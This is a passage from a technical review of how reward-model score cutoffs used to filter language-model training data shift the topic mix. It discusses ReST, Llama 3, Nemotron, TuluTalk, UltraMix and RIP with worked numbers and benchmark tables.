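| 90% | −0.94 | 83% | 97% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 25% | 1.26 | 10% | 40% | 79% |
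| 10% | 1.94 | 2.6% | 17% | 87% |
| 1% | 3.08 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 95% |

Raising the cutoff to get better data also makes the offset distort the mix of topics more, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster further from the mean. At a score of c, topic B has e^(c − 0.5) times as many responses as topic A, which is about 2 times at the 25% cutoff and 13 times at the 1% cutoff.

Differences in spread can change the mix of topics even when the averages are equal. If both topics have a mean of 0 but topic B's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, keeping the top 25% of responses sets the cutoff at about 0.92. About 18% of topic A and 32% of topic B pass, so topic B makes up 64% of the kept data. A strict cutoff could increase the share of topics such as mathematics, where answers are often either right or badly wrong, even if they don't have a high offset.

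The offset also makes selection within topics less effective. The cutoff of 1.26 is very strict for topic A and lenient for topic B, which supplies most of the selected data. We can compare the average quality of the selected responses under three rules, each keeping a quarter of the data. The first column of numbers assumes that topic B's higher scores come entirely from an arbitrary offset. The second assumes that its responses really are better by 1.

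| Selection rule | Average quality if the gap is arbitrary | Average quality if the gap is real |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% of the pool | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| Top 25% of each topic | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| Best of four for each prompt | 1.03 | 1.53 |

Separate cutoffs for each topic give better responses than one global threshold if the gap is arbitrary, but worse responses if it is real. Pooled selection beats best-of-four selection in both cases because it doesn't have to take a response from every prompt. That advantage disappears when an arbitrary gap is large. With a gap of 2, the pooled top quarter averages only 0.89, and 96% of it comes from topic B. A moderate arbitrary gap therefore harms the topic mix more than the quality of individual responses.

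Maximizing average quality can also be the wrong aim. If topic A's responses are worse because the language model is bad at that topic, the model probably needs training on that topic most, but a global threshold removes most of topic A's responses.

### ReST: raising the threshold step by step

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes an influential early use of global thresholds. The method alternates between Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the language model writes many responses to each prompt. In an Improve step, the developer fine-tunes the model on every example that scores above a threshold τ. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, each with a higher threshold than the last, so the model trains on smaller and smaller sets of higher-scoring examples. Scores were scaled to run from 0 to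 1, and the thresholds came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0 means keeping everything.

The paper's formula for the filtered data shows that the threshold acts on prompts as well as responses. The probability of a prompt and response appearing together after filtering is proportional to their original joint probability if the score is above τ, and is zero otherwise. Adding up over all responses to a prompt x gives

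new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × chance that a response to x scores above τ

This is the topic-share formula applied to single prompts, so raising the cutoff shifts the training data further towards the prompts whose responses score highest.

Gulcehre and colleagues applied ReST only to machine translation, where each prompt is a sentence to translate. Each dataset covered one language pair (German to English, Chinese to English or English to Chinese), so no threshold was applied across different kinds of task. The reward model, Metric X, was trained on experts' evaluations of translations, which give its scores a target level that preference pairs would not. Offsets should therefore matter less in this setting than in a general chat dataset.

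ReST raised reward model scores. On German to English, the average reward on a 0 to 100 scale was 70.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step with three more Improve steps. Human raters also preferred the translations from every version of ReST to those from ordinary fine-tuning. But their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's, and a single Grow step seemed best by their ratings.

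Gulcehre and colleagues recognised that a single threshold could leave harder sentences with no training data at all, and they tried two alternatives on the German sentences. One keeps the translations above a chosen percentile of the scores for the same sentence. At the 90th percentile, with 100 translations for each sentence, this means the best ten. The other sets a separate threshold for each sentence x:

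τ(x) = γ × highest score for x + (1 − γ) × average score for x

where γ runs from 0 to 1. An offset b(x) raises the highest score, the average score and therefore the threshold by the same amount, so it has no effect on which translations pass.

Both alternatives performed about as well as the global threshold. This is a rare direct comparison of the two approaches, and it suggests that a global threshold can do little harm when all prompts involve the same kind of task. It is much weaker evidence about datasets that mix tasks. The comparison also measured success by the same reward model's average score, so it could not detect errors introduced by that model.

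*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a successor to ReST that uses no learned scores. Each response to a mathematics or programming problem receives a reward of 1 or 0, and training uses only the successful responses, so the cutoff means the same thing for every problem. The topic-share formula still applies. If the language model succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy problems and 10% of attempts at hard ones, and the two are equally common, easy problems will make up 90% of the successful responses unless the developer limits how many to keep for each problem. Correcting the reward model would not remove this shift, because it results from real differences in difficulty.

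### The Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 filters

Meta used both kinds of selection in 2024 when it built its Llama 3 models. For each prompt its annotators wrote, it typically sampled 10 to 30 responses and kept the one with the highest reward model score. Later, when pruning its fine-tuning data, Meta counted a sample as high quality if its score was in the top quartile. Meta had trained the reward model on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and this training didn't make the scores of a coding answer and a chat reply comparable.

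A sample outside the top quartile could still be kept. Meta also had a version of Llama 3 rate each sample, on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code, and kept every sample that either method marked as high quality. The two methods often disagreed, and using both found more of the good samples in Meta's internal test. This probably limited the damage from offsets, since a good response with a low reward model score could still be kept if Llama 3 rated it highly. Meta also sorted its data by topic and adjusted the mix in every round of training, which could correct a shift in topics caused by the filter.

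Another Llama 3 filter used a cutoff on a defined scale. An earlier version of the model gave each coding response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the responses that earned both. Performance on benchmarks fell at first, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts, so Meta revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. The points were meant to have the same meaning on every prompt, but responses to hard prompts passed less often, so the filter shifted the dataset toward easier prompts, as the formula predicts.

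The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model whose fine-tuning data was more than 98% synthetic, meaning written by other language models. Nvidia trained a reward model to predict five ratings from HelpSteer2, including helpfulness and correctness, and combined them into a single score with a weighted sum. It then scored synthetic three-turn dialogues and dropped those that fell below "a predetermined threshold".

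Scores from such a model are easier to interpret than Bradley–Terry scores, which don't correspond to points on a rating scale. NVIDIA's documentation page *Reward Models*, which recommends reward scores for filtering datasets, gives an example in which the Nemotron-4 reward model scores a reply about sightseeing in Paris 1.6 for helpfulness and 3.3 for coherence. HelpSteer2's annotators used a scale from 0 to 4, so 1.6 is a little below the middle and 3.3 is near the top.

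Even so, the ratings did little to establish what Nvidia's threshold meant for coding. The synthetic prompts included coding tasks, which HelpSteer2 leaves out, so how high the reward model scored responses to those tasks depended on how it generalised from other subjects.

For the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia had one language model answer both synthetic prompts and real users' prompts, and the reward model gave higher average helpfulness scores to the answers to synthetic prompts. The report concludes that the real prompts are harder, since it is easier to be helpful with a simple request. That may well be true, but a difference in offset between the two sets of prompts would produce the same gap. In either case, applying one threshold to both sets would remove a larger share of the answers to real users.

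### A cutoff at zero

In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) filtered reasoning data for a competition that provided only 24 labelled examples. They had GPT-4o write structured solutions to questions from LogiQA, a collection of logic puzzles. Removing malformed solutions reduced the set from 7,376 questions to 1,940. They then scored each remaining solution with a small public reward model from the GRM family, which learns from preference pairs, and kept those that scored above zero, a cutoff that can look like a natural boundary between good and bad responses.

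Preference pairs do not determine where a reward model's zero lies, even for a single prompt, so the level of the scores can vary widely between models. In the RAFT experiments, Dong and colleagues subtracted a constant from the scores before using PPO so that the language model would start with an average of about zero. The constant was 4.82 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters and 14.4 for one with 13 billion, although both were trained on the same dataset. A cutoff of 10 would be far above the smaller model's average and far below the larger model's, and a cutoff of zero would probably keep nearly every response scored by the larger model.

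The prompt can also affect which solutions pass. Yuan and colleagues scored each of 1,940 solutions twice, once with only the instructions in the prompt and once with five similar solved examples added. Adding the examples raised the number of solutions scoring above zero from 1,309 to 1,377. The solutions were identical, so the change of prompt must explain the difference. The net change is only 68 solutions, but more may have crossed the cutoff, because some could have risen above it while others fell below.

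Filtering nevertheless improved the results. The best version averaged the two scores and kept 1,346 solutions. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Training data | Questions | Statements | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,940 well-formed solutions | 56.87 | 36.72 | 10.80 | 5.20 |
| The 1,346 with an average score above zero | 66.71 | 39.21 | 14.92 | 8.98 |

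The smaller dataset gave better results on every measure, so the filter must have removed mostly unhelpful solutions. But the cutoff of zero was arbitrary. It happened to remove the lowest-scoring 31% of this dataset, and a cutoff of −1 or 1 might have worked better or worse. All the data came from one kind of puzzle, which limits how much the offsets could vary. With a mixture of puzzles, poems and code, the same cutoff could remove most of the responses on one subject and almost none on another.

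### What recent reports describe

Nvidia's reports from late 2025 and 2026 describe a different approach from its 2024 filter. For training on human preferences, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses to the same prompt, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. Nvidia chose this type over Bradley–Terry reward models because several studies found that it generalises better and is harder to exploit. Comparing two responses to the same prompt also avoids the need to compare scores across prompts, though the paper doesn't give this as a reason.

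In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a similar reward model compares every pair of responses that the language model samples for a prompt, making K(K − 1)/2 comparisons for K responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reduces this to K by comparing each response with one fixed response to the same prompt, written by Google's Gemma 4. For tasks such as competitive programming, Nvidia uses programs that check the answer. These methods are for reinforcement learning and do not replace data filtering, but they show that Nvidia prefers to compare responses within a prompt when no program can check the answer.

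Several recent systems still filter with cutoffs but apply them to ratings with written definitions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes how Gemma 4 translated English documents into Indian languages and then rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the original. For twelve languages, Nvidia kept translations that scored at least 75. Gemma 4 rewrote the rest using the errors it had found, and Nvidia kept those that passed a second check. Rewriting affects the topic mix because it allows more of the difficult documents to pass.

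Nvidia set a separate threshold for each of ten languages with less available text, such as Santali and Bodo. This keeps a constant difference in scores between languages from affecting how much text each contributes, provided there is good evidence for where to set each threshold. The paper also warns that a model that rates its own translations may rate them too highly.

*FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model to score synthetic questions and answers from 1 (the answer is irrelevant) to 5 (it addresses the question without padding), and keeps those that score 4 or more. *WebSTAR* (2025) filters the individual steps of AI agents that operate a computer. OpenAI's o4-mini grades each step, and the cutoff is 5 because the instructions define 5 as borderline, for a partly correct step. In a comparison with human judgments of 100 steps, o4-mini was often harsher on exploratory steps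 that weren't wrong.

*WebSTAR* also controls for the amount of data by training on 100,000 steps at every cutoff. Most threshold experiments need this control because a higher cutoff normally leaves less data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of quality and quantity. A cutoff of 5 proved a good compromise between removing bad steps and keeping enough data. The mix of tasks can still change with the cutoff, which could explain part of the difference in results.

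Written definitions give a cutoff an intended meaning, but the judge may not apply them evenly across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that language model judges' ratings clustered by prompt about as strongly as reward model scores did. A single global cutoff is still easy to use. An example in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, sets a reward threshold of 0.7 for all the questions and answers generated from a document.

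### When a global threshold still helps

A global threshold works well for removing responses that are far worse than normal ones. Normal responses in topics A and B again have mean scores of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 5% of the responses in each topic are broken, for instance empty, garbled or in the wrong language, and score 6 points lower on average, with the same standard deviation. A cutoff of −3 removes 99.9% of the broken responses in topic A and 97.7% in topic B. It also removes about one normal response in 740 from topic A and almost none from topic B. Topic B's share of the data rises only from 50% to 50.1%.

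This works because the gap between normal and broken responses is much larger than the difference between the offsets. The cutoff has to be below nearly all the normal responses in the lowest-scoring topic and above nearly all the broken responses in the highest-scoring one. If the offsets differed by 6, no cutoff could be both, because a broken response in one topic would score the same as a normal response in the other.

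A lenient cutoff is also safe because it cannot change the mix of topics much. If at least 95% of the responses in every topic pass, then at least 95% of all responses remain, so the topic-share formula multiplies each topic's share by a factor between 0.95 and 1/0.95. A topic that makes up 20% of the data will end up between 19% and about 21%, whatever the offsets are. A developer can check that the 95% condition holds by measuring the pass rate in each topic, without knowing the offsets.

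A low cutoff removes broken responses only if the reward model gives them low scores, which is not guaranteed. Gulcehre and colleagues found that Metric X's scores varied widely for translations that people had rated as poor, probably because its training data consisted mostly of good translations. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score. Before using a low cutoff, a developer can add deliberately broken responses to every topic and check how many the cutoff removes.

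Best-of-K selection also works well with a low global threshold. Best-of-K compares responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels, and the threshold removes the winner when every candidate was broken.

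## What thresholds did to the topic mix of open datasets

Open datasets let outsiders measure what a filter removes. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, labelled nearly two million training samples by topic and quality, then trained language models on the best of them. Their first filter cut some topics sharply, but most of that shift came from a rule about prompt quality, and much less from the reward score cutoff.

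### How Djuhera and colleagues labelled the samples

The study covered two datasets for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example responses. Tulu-3-SFT-Mix (Tulu) has about 940,000 samples. About 95% of them are single-turn (one prompt and one response), and over a third are mathematics. SmolTalk has about a million samples. About 70% are multi-turn conversations, and editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up a larger share than in Tulu.

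The labels came from Magpie, an open annotation tool. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each sample to one of 12 task categories and rated the prompt's difficulty and its clarity, the latter from very poor to excellent. The labelling failed on less than 3% of samples.

FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scored the responses in the 1.2 million single-turn samples. For multi-turn samples, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated the whole conversation from 0 to 5.

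One passage of the paper defines the single-turn score as the response's score minus the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which would cancel the prompt offset, but another describes a plain score with nothing subtracted. The results fit the plain score better. Most responses to excellent prompts scored between +1 and +5, while most responses to very poor prompts scored between −11 and −7. A very poor prompt should also lower the reference response's score, so the gap would probably be smaller if that score had been subtracted.

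### Scores by task category

The table shows where the single-turn scores lay.

| Task category | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Almost all at or above 0, peak +1 to +3 | Almost all at or above 0, peak +1 to +3 |
| Mathematics | Almost all at or above 0, peak +1 to +3 | Spread evenly around 0 |
| Information seeking, reasoning, data analysis | Near 0, some negative scores | Near 0, some scores down to −5 |
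| Advice, brainstorming, creative writing | Many low scores, down to −12 | Many low scores, down to −7 |

Djuhera and colleagues concluded from these distributions that a cutoff of 0 or 1 would give a cleaner single-turn subset "dominated by Math and Coding tasks". That is probably true, but those two categories already make up about 53% of Tulu's single-turn samples and 75% of SmolTalk's. The cutoff's effect on the topic mix is how much it would increase those shares.

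If every mathematics and coding sample in Tulu passed a cutoff of 0, along with half of everything else, those two categories would grow from 53% to 69% of the single-turn data. In SmolTalk, the same cutoff would remove roughly half of the mathematics. If all the coding samples passed and half of every other category did, coding would grow from 23% to 37%, but mathematics would shrink from 52% to 42%. These pass rates are illustrative because the paper describes the distributions without giving exact rates.

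So mathematics has no fixed advantage with this reward model. Much of Tulu's mathematics is problems written around invented personas, whereas SmolTalk's comes from collections such as NuminaMath and MetaMathQA. Tulu's solutions may be better, or their layout may get higher scores from FsfairX. The offset could also differ between kinds of mathematics prompt. Distinguishing these explanations would require more than the scores.

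Difficulty, by contrast, hardly affected the scores. Tulu's single-turn scores ran from about −14 to +7 at every difficulty level, and in SmolTalk the peak moved only from about +1 to 0 on the hardest prompts. This is evidence against the idea that hard prompts score low and that a cutoff therefore removes them. Meta's coding filter did remove hard prompts, but it graded correctness and style, and its responses came from a single model. Difficulty in this study is Llama's estimate of how much reasoning and knowledge a prompt requires, so a prompt labeled hard can still have an excellent answer in a curated dataset.

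### The first recipe

The first filter kept only samples with a prompt rated excellent and a high-scoring response. Single-turn responses had to score above the median of the excellent single-turn samples in the same dataset, and multi-turn responses had to score the full 5.

Djuhera and colleagues tested the recipe on a representative tenth of each dataset (about 100,000 samples) to save computing time. The filter kept about 80,000 of the combined 200,000 samples, and they call this smaller mixture TuluTalk-80k. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set. The table also includes TuluTalk-83k, a corrected version of the mixture.

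| Benchmark | Tulu-100k | SmolTalk-100k | TuluTalk-80k | TuluTalk-83k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 48.07 | 48.88 | 48.33 | 48.55 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.03 | 65.66 | 64.38 | 63.94 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 50.61 | 52.44 | 48.76 | 51.22 |
| HumanEval+ (coding, stricter tests) | 30.61 | 34.51 | 32.43 | 32.44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65.88 | 67.70 | 66.64 | 69.45 |

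On average, TuluTalk-80k did slightly better than the Tulu sample and slightly worse than the SmolTalk sample, with a fifth less data than either. It was weakest on following instructions and on HumanEval. The coding loss is small, though. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model trained on TuluTalk-80k solved three fewer than the Tulu model and six fewer than the SmolTalk model. It did better than the Tulu model on HumanEval+.

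Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed too many samples that teach a model to follow instructions. Many such samples fall under information seeking, advice, creative writing and reasoning, and all four categories had shrunk. Information seeking made up 25% of Tulu and 20% of SmolTalk but only 12% of TuluTalk-80k.

### Which part of the filter changed the mix

The requirement for excellent prompts favoured mathematics even without the reward cutoff. In Tulu, Llama rated 96% of mathematics prompts excellent, against 71% of coding prompts and 34% of information-seeking prompts. Given these pass rates, the topic-share formula gives the mix that would remain if the developer kept every sample with an excellent prompt, whatever its reward score.

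| Task category | Tulu, before | Tulu, excellent prompts only | SmolTalk, before | SmolTalk, excellent prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 55% | 23% | 33% |
| Coding | 15% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 14% | 20% | 14% |

Without a reward cutoff, information seeking would have fallen to about 14% in both datasets. The actual share was 12%, so the cutoff seems to account for about two percentage points of the fall. This is an estimate, because the final mix also depends on how many samples came from each dataset and each type of conversation.

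The prompt rule and the reward cutoff also overlap. FsfairX scored responses to clear prompts higher, so the prompt rule had removed many of the lowest-scoring samples before the cutoff applied. A global threshold on the raw data could well have changed the topic mix much more.

Single-turn and multi-turn samples were also scored on different scales. The median cutoff removed half of the single-turn samples that had excellent prompts, while the multi-turn cutoff removed very few samples because nearly 90% of all multi-turn samples had a score of 5. This disadvantaged categories with many single-turn samples. In SmolTalk, 54% of coding samples are single-turn, compared with 3% of brainstorming samples, so coding may have lost more samples than its high scores would suggest.

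None of this shows that offsets caused the lower benchmark results. HumanEval fell even though coding had high reward scores and was not among the categories that Djuhera and colleagues identified as shrinking. TuluTalk-80k also differed from the two comparison sets in size and source mix. A cleaner test would drop the prompt rule and compare one cutoff for all categories with a separate cutoff for each, keeping the number of samples the same.

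### Putting topics back

The second recipe starts from the same selection and looks for task categories whose share has dropped by more than a set amount. For those categories only, it relaxes the standards in two ways:

- With an excellent prompt, a multi-turn sample now needs only a 4, and a single-turn sample needs to score above the 25th percentile instead of the median.
- With a merely good prompt, a multi-turn sample needs a 5, and a single-turn sample needs to be in the top quarter of single-turn samples with good prompts.

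The last rule compares each response with responses to prompts of similar quality. Responses to good prompts mostly scored between −5 and +1, so few could have passed a cutoff based on responses to excellent prompts.

This added about 3,000 samples to make TuluTalk-83k. The Llama model's average rose by 0.22 points, and it solved four more HumanEval problems. But its IFEval score fell slightly further, although the new samples were meant to improve instruction following. The largest gain in the table was in school mathematics, which the change did not target. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B did improve on IFEval, from 49.19 to 52.50. Such uneven results from a 4% change in the data are weak evidence that restoring the topics caused the gains.

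Djuhera and colleagues then applied the second recipe to the full datasets. The result, TuluTalk, has 808,000 samples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. The table shows the averages over the same 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Samples | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Both, unfiltered | 1.98 million | 50.74 | 35.73 |
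| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

TuluTalk has the highest average for both models, but it leads the next best dataset by only 0.24 points for Llama and 0.16 for SmolLM2. More impressively, it matched or beat the unfiltered combination with about 40% of the data. Tulu remained better for coding, scoring 58.54 on HumanEval against TuluTalk's 56.49. Nobody trained a model on a full-size version of the first recipe, so the effect of restoring the topics at this scale is unknown.

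### The same approach with preference pairs

Several of the same researchers later studied data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) labelled five open datasets. The largest, TuluDPO, has about 273,000 pairs. The others are ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only coding tasks.

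FsfairX scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs, and most task categories had a noticeable share of disagreements. Code-Preference-Pairs had fewer disagreements. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, offsets between prompts cannot explain the disagreements, and the comparisons cannot be used to tell whether some categories score higher than others.

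The study also found that harder prompts tended to have higher average scores, for both chosen and rejected responses, in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs. An offset would raise both scores, but so would using stronger models to answer the harder prompts. Either way, these datasets give even less support than Tulu and SmolTalk to the idea that hard prompts score low.

The filter kept a pair if the prompt was good or excellent, the difficulty was above "very easy", and the chosen response outscored the rejected one. It then kept only those pairs whose chosen response scored above the 25th percentile for its dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs the cutoff was the 80th percentile, to keep coding from taking up too much of the mixture. After removing duplicate prompts, Djuhera and colleagues had 170,000 pairs.

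The separate percentiles cancel any constant difference in scores between datasets, but the same cutoff still applies to every topic within a dataset. Keeping three quarters of the pairs can raise a topic's share by at most a third, but a low-scoring topic could still lose most of its pairs.

The new mixture had less information seeking and reasoning than TuluDPO, and more coding. As before, they corrected this by adding data, first 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs that scored above the 70th percentile but had prompts of only average quality. They call the final mixture of 190,000 pairs UltraMix. The benchmark rows are averages over 14 benchmarks for two models already fine-tuned on Tulu.

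| | TuluDPO | First filter (170,000) | UltraMix (190,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 31.4% | 32.7% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 53.96 | 54.16 | 56.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, average | 59.56 | 60.48 | 62.05 |

The shares are approximate. In another table in the paper, information seeking is 48.6% of TuluDPO and mathematics is 5.3%, which conflicts with the paper's description of the dataset. Every change from TuluDPO to the first filter has the same direction in both tables. Much of the rise in coding is unrelated to reward scores, because Code-Preference-Pairs supplied 6% of the filtered mixture.

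After the first filter, coding made up a larger share of the data than in TuluDPO, yet HumanEval scores fell from 67.24 to 65.61 for Llama and from 80.49 to 78.05 for Qwen. The researchers argue that the number of coding and mathematics samples matters more than their share. They may be right, but one of the paper's two tables implies that the number of coding pairs rose, and the other implies that it fell.

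UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and had the best average on all eight models in the study, which is much stronger evidence for the recipe than TuluTalk's narrow lead. It is less clear how much of the gain came from correcting the topics, because the last step changed more than the topic mix. That step supposedly added 3,000 pairs, but the paper's figures imply that about 12,000 more pairs came from TuluDPO and about 9,000 fewer from UltraFeedback. Removing duplicates may explain this, since the two datasets overlap.

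The study offers better evidence about the rule that the chosen response must outscore the rejected one. Applying that rule alone to each of the five datasets raised the average for both models. For TuluDPO, it rose from 53.96 to 54.94 with Llama and from 59.56 to 60.48 with Qwen. On the combined data, however, the rule alone gave the Llama model an average of 51.74, and filtering only on prompt quality gave 53.29, both below the 53.96 from unfiltered TuluDPO. No experiment isolated the percentile cutoff, the one part of the recipe that compares reward scores across prompts.

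### A cutoff for each dataset, chosen by experiment

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a more empirical way to choose cutoffs. Selene Mini is a small language model that judges other models' output. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 data points from 16 public datasets. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, to filter four of the largest datasets, which they expected to vary most in quality.

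Each of the four datasets had its own cutoff. The developers trained models on one dataset at a time and compared the results, both to choose the cutoff and to decide whether to include the filtered dataset at all. Separate cutoffs handle any constant difference in scores between datasets, as standardising scores within each domain would, and the experiments also show how strict each cutoff should be.

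An appendix shows that the effect of filtering varied between the four datasets. This could be because ArmoRM's scores track quality better on some datasets than on others, or because some datasets contained more bad data. Either way, a cutoff that works on one dataset is a poor guide to what will work on another.

The finished model averaged 0.756 across three types of judging task, compared with 0.660 for the Llama model it started from. The filter's contribution to that gain is unknown, because the developers also added written critiques to the data and removed critiques that contradicted their own verdicts. The method requires a training run for every candidate cutoff, which is practical for a small model and four datasets but takes a lot of compute for a large model. Each dataset's cutoff also applies to all its topics, so in a dataset as varied as Tulu it could favour coding over creative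 writing just as a global threshold would.

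## Choosing prompts by the score of their worst response

The filters described so far mostly judge individual responses. Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), introduced in *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), uses the scores of a prompt's responses to decide whether to keep the prompt, and it relies heavily on the score of the worst response. That score includes the prompt offset, so the experiments with RIP help show whether score differences between prompts do more good than harm.

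### How RIP works

RIP prepares data for DPO. In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, took 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they were going to train, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response y_c, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response y_r. RIP then calculates three numbers for each prompt:

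m_1 = r(x, y_r), the score of the worst response

m_2 = length of y_r

m_3 = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r), the gap between best and worst

A prompt stays in the dataset if m_1 and m_2 are high enough and m_3 is low enough. The reasoning is that an unclear prompt tends to get poor responses, which vary a lot because the model guesses differently each time. Length is included because earlier studies found that models trained on longer responses, even longer rejected ones, performed better.

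Adding an offset b(x) to every score for a prompt changes only the first of these numbers:

m_1′ = m_1 + b(x), m_2′ = m_2, m_3′ = m_3

The best version of RIP put each cutoff at the median. A prompt needed a worst score of at least 0.126, a length of at least 1,878 (presumably characters) and a gap of no more than 0.042. ArmoRM's scores fall in a narrow range, so even a small offset can matter. A prompt whose responses score between 0.120 and 0.155 fails. If its offset were 0.01 higher, the scores would be between 0.130 and 0.165 and the prompt would pass, even though the gap would still be 0.035. However, ArmoRM learned from absolute ratings as well as preference pairs, so its offsets are probably less arbitrary than those of a plain Bradley–Terry model.

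### Results on WildChat and HelpSteer2

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench, where language models judge answers to difficult questions from real users.

| Training data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | none | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
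| WildChat, worst score and length only | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| WildChat, full RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| HelpSteer2, RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B Instruct** | none | 38.9 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| WildChat, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| WildChat, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

On WildChat, RIP removed 77% of the prompts and raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4 points. No other filter produced a win rate above 49.0, including one that had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model rate the prompts. RIP's advantage was less clear on Arena-Hard, where it scored 43.1. A filter that kept prompts whose best and worst responses shared many words scored 42.6, well within the margin of error.

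Yu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from training on fewer prompts or from avoiding terrible rejected responses. Performance on unfiltered WildChat data rose with the number of prompts until it levelled off at around 20,000, so using fewer prompts does not explain the gain by itself. When they kept every prompt but used a response at the 25th percentile of scores as the rejected one, the win rate was 48.2, about the same as without filtering. The gain therefore seems to come from the choice of which prompts to remove.

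Adding the gap test removed a third of the prompts that had passed the other two tests and raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.7 points, although the unadjusted rate rose from 52.9 to 57.2.

HelpSteer2 has human ratings in place of reward model scores, but the best RIP filter for that dataset used only the length of the worse response, with a cutoff of 1,303. The improvement from 25.2 to 34.6 is therefore not evidence for or against comparing scores across prompts.

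For the 70B model, Yu and colleagues used the same cutoffs as for the 8B model, but with 32 responses per prompt instead of 64. Of the prompts, 44% passed, compared with 23% for the 8B model. Offsets do not depend on which model writes the responses, so they cannot explain this difference if the two samples of WildChat prompts were similar. The larger model probably wrote better or longer responses, and the worst of 32 responses is usually not as bad as the worst of 64. Whether a prompt passes a fixed cutoff therefore depends on the ability of the language model as well as the quality of the prompt.

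RIP also worked when a language model assigned the scores, but less well. Each response's score was its average rating, from 0 to 10, over ten attempts by the 405B Llama model. Filtering by these scores raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.1 to 44.3.

### Comparing the worst score with length and the gap

Yu and colleagues also filtered WildChat by one measure at a time. They trained a model on each filtered set and used ArmoRM to score its responses to 470 validation prompts, which they had also used to decide when to stop training. Without filtering, the average score was 0.1831. The table shows how much each filter added to that average, in thousandths of a point.

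| Share of prompts kept | Worst score | Length of worst response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Best 40% | 4.9 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Best quarter | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

When half of the prompts were kept, the three measures did about equally well, so the worst score had no advantage from including the offset. With stricter cutoffs, the worst score did much better than the other two. Using all three together added 6.7. These results suggest that differences in level between prompts contain information that the gap leaves out. However, ArmoRM both filtered the prompts and judged the trained models, which may have favoured the filter based directly on its scores.

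In a second analysis, GPT-4 Turbo, not ArmoRM, rated the 20,000 prompts from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful for training), without seeing any responses. Yu and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or 4 as low quality. They also had GPT-4 answer each prompt three times and called a prompt unsafe if GPT-4 refused at least once for safety reasons.

| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
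| None | 31.59% | 12.27% |
| Worst score | 7.89% | 0.04% |
| Length of worst response | 14.45% | 0.02% |
| Gap | 26.50% | 8.07% |
| Full RIP | 0.00% | 0.00% |

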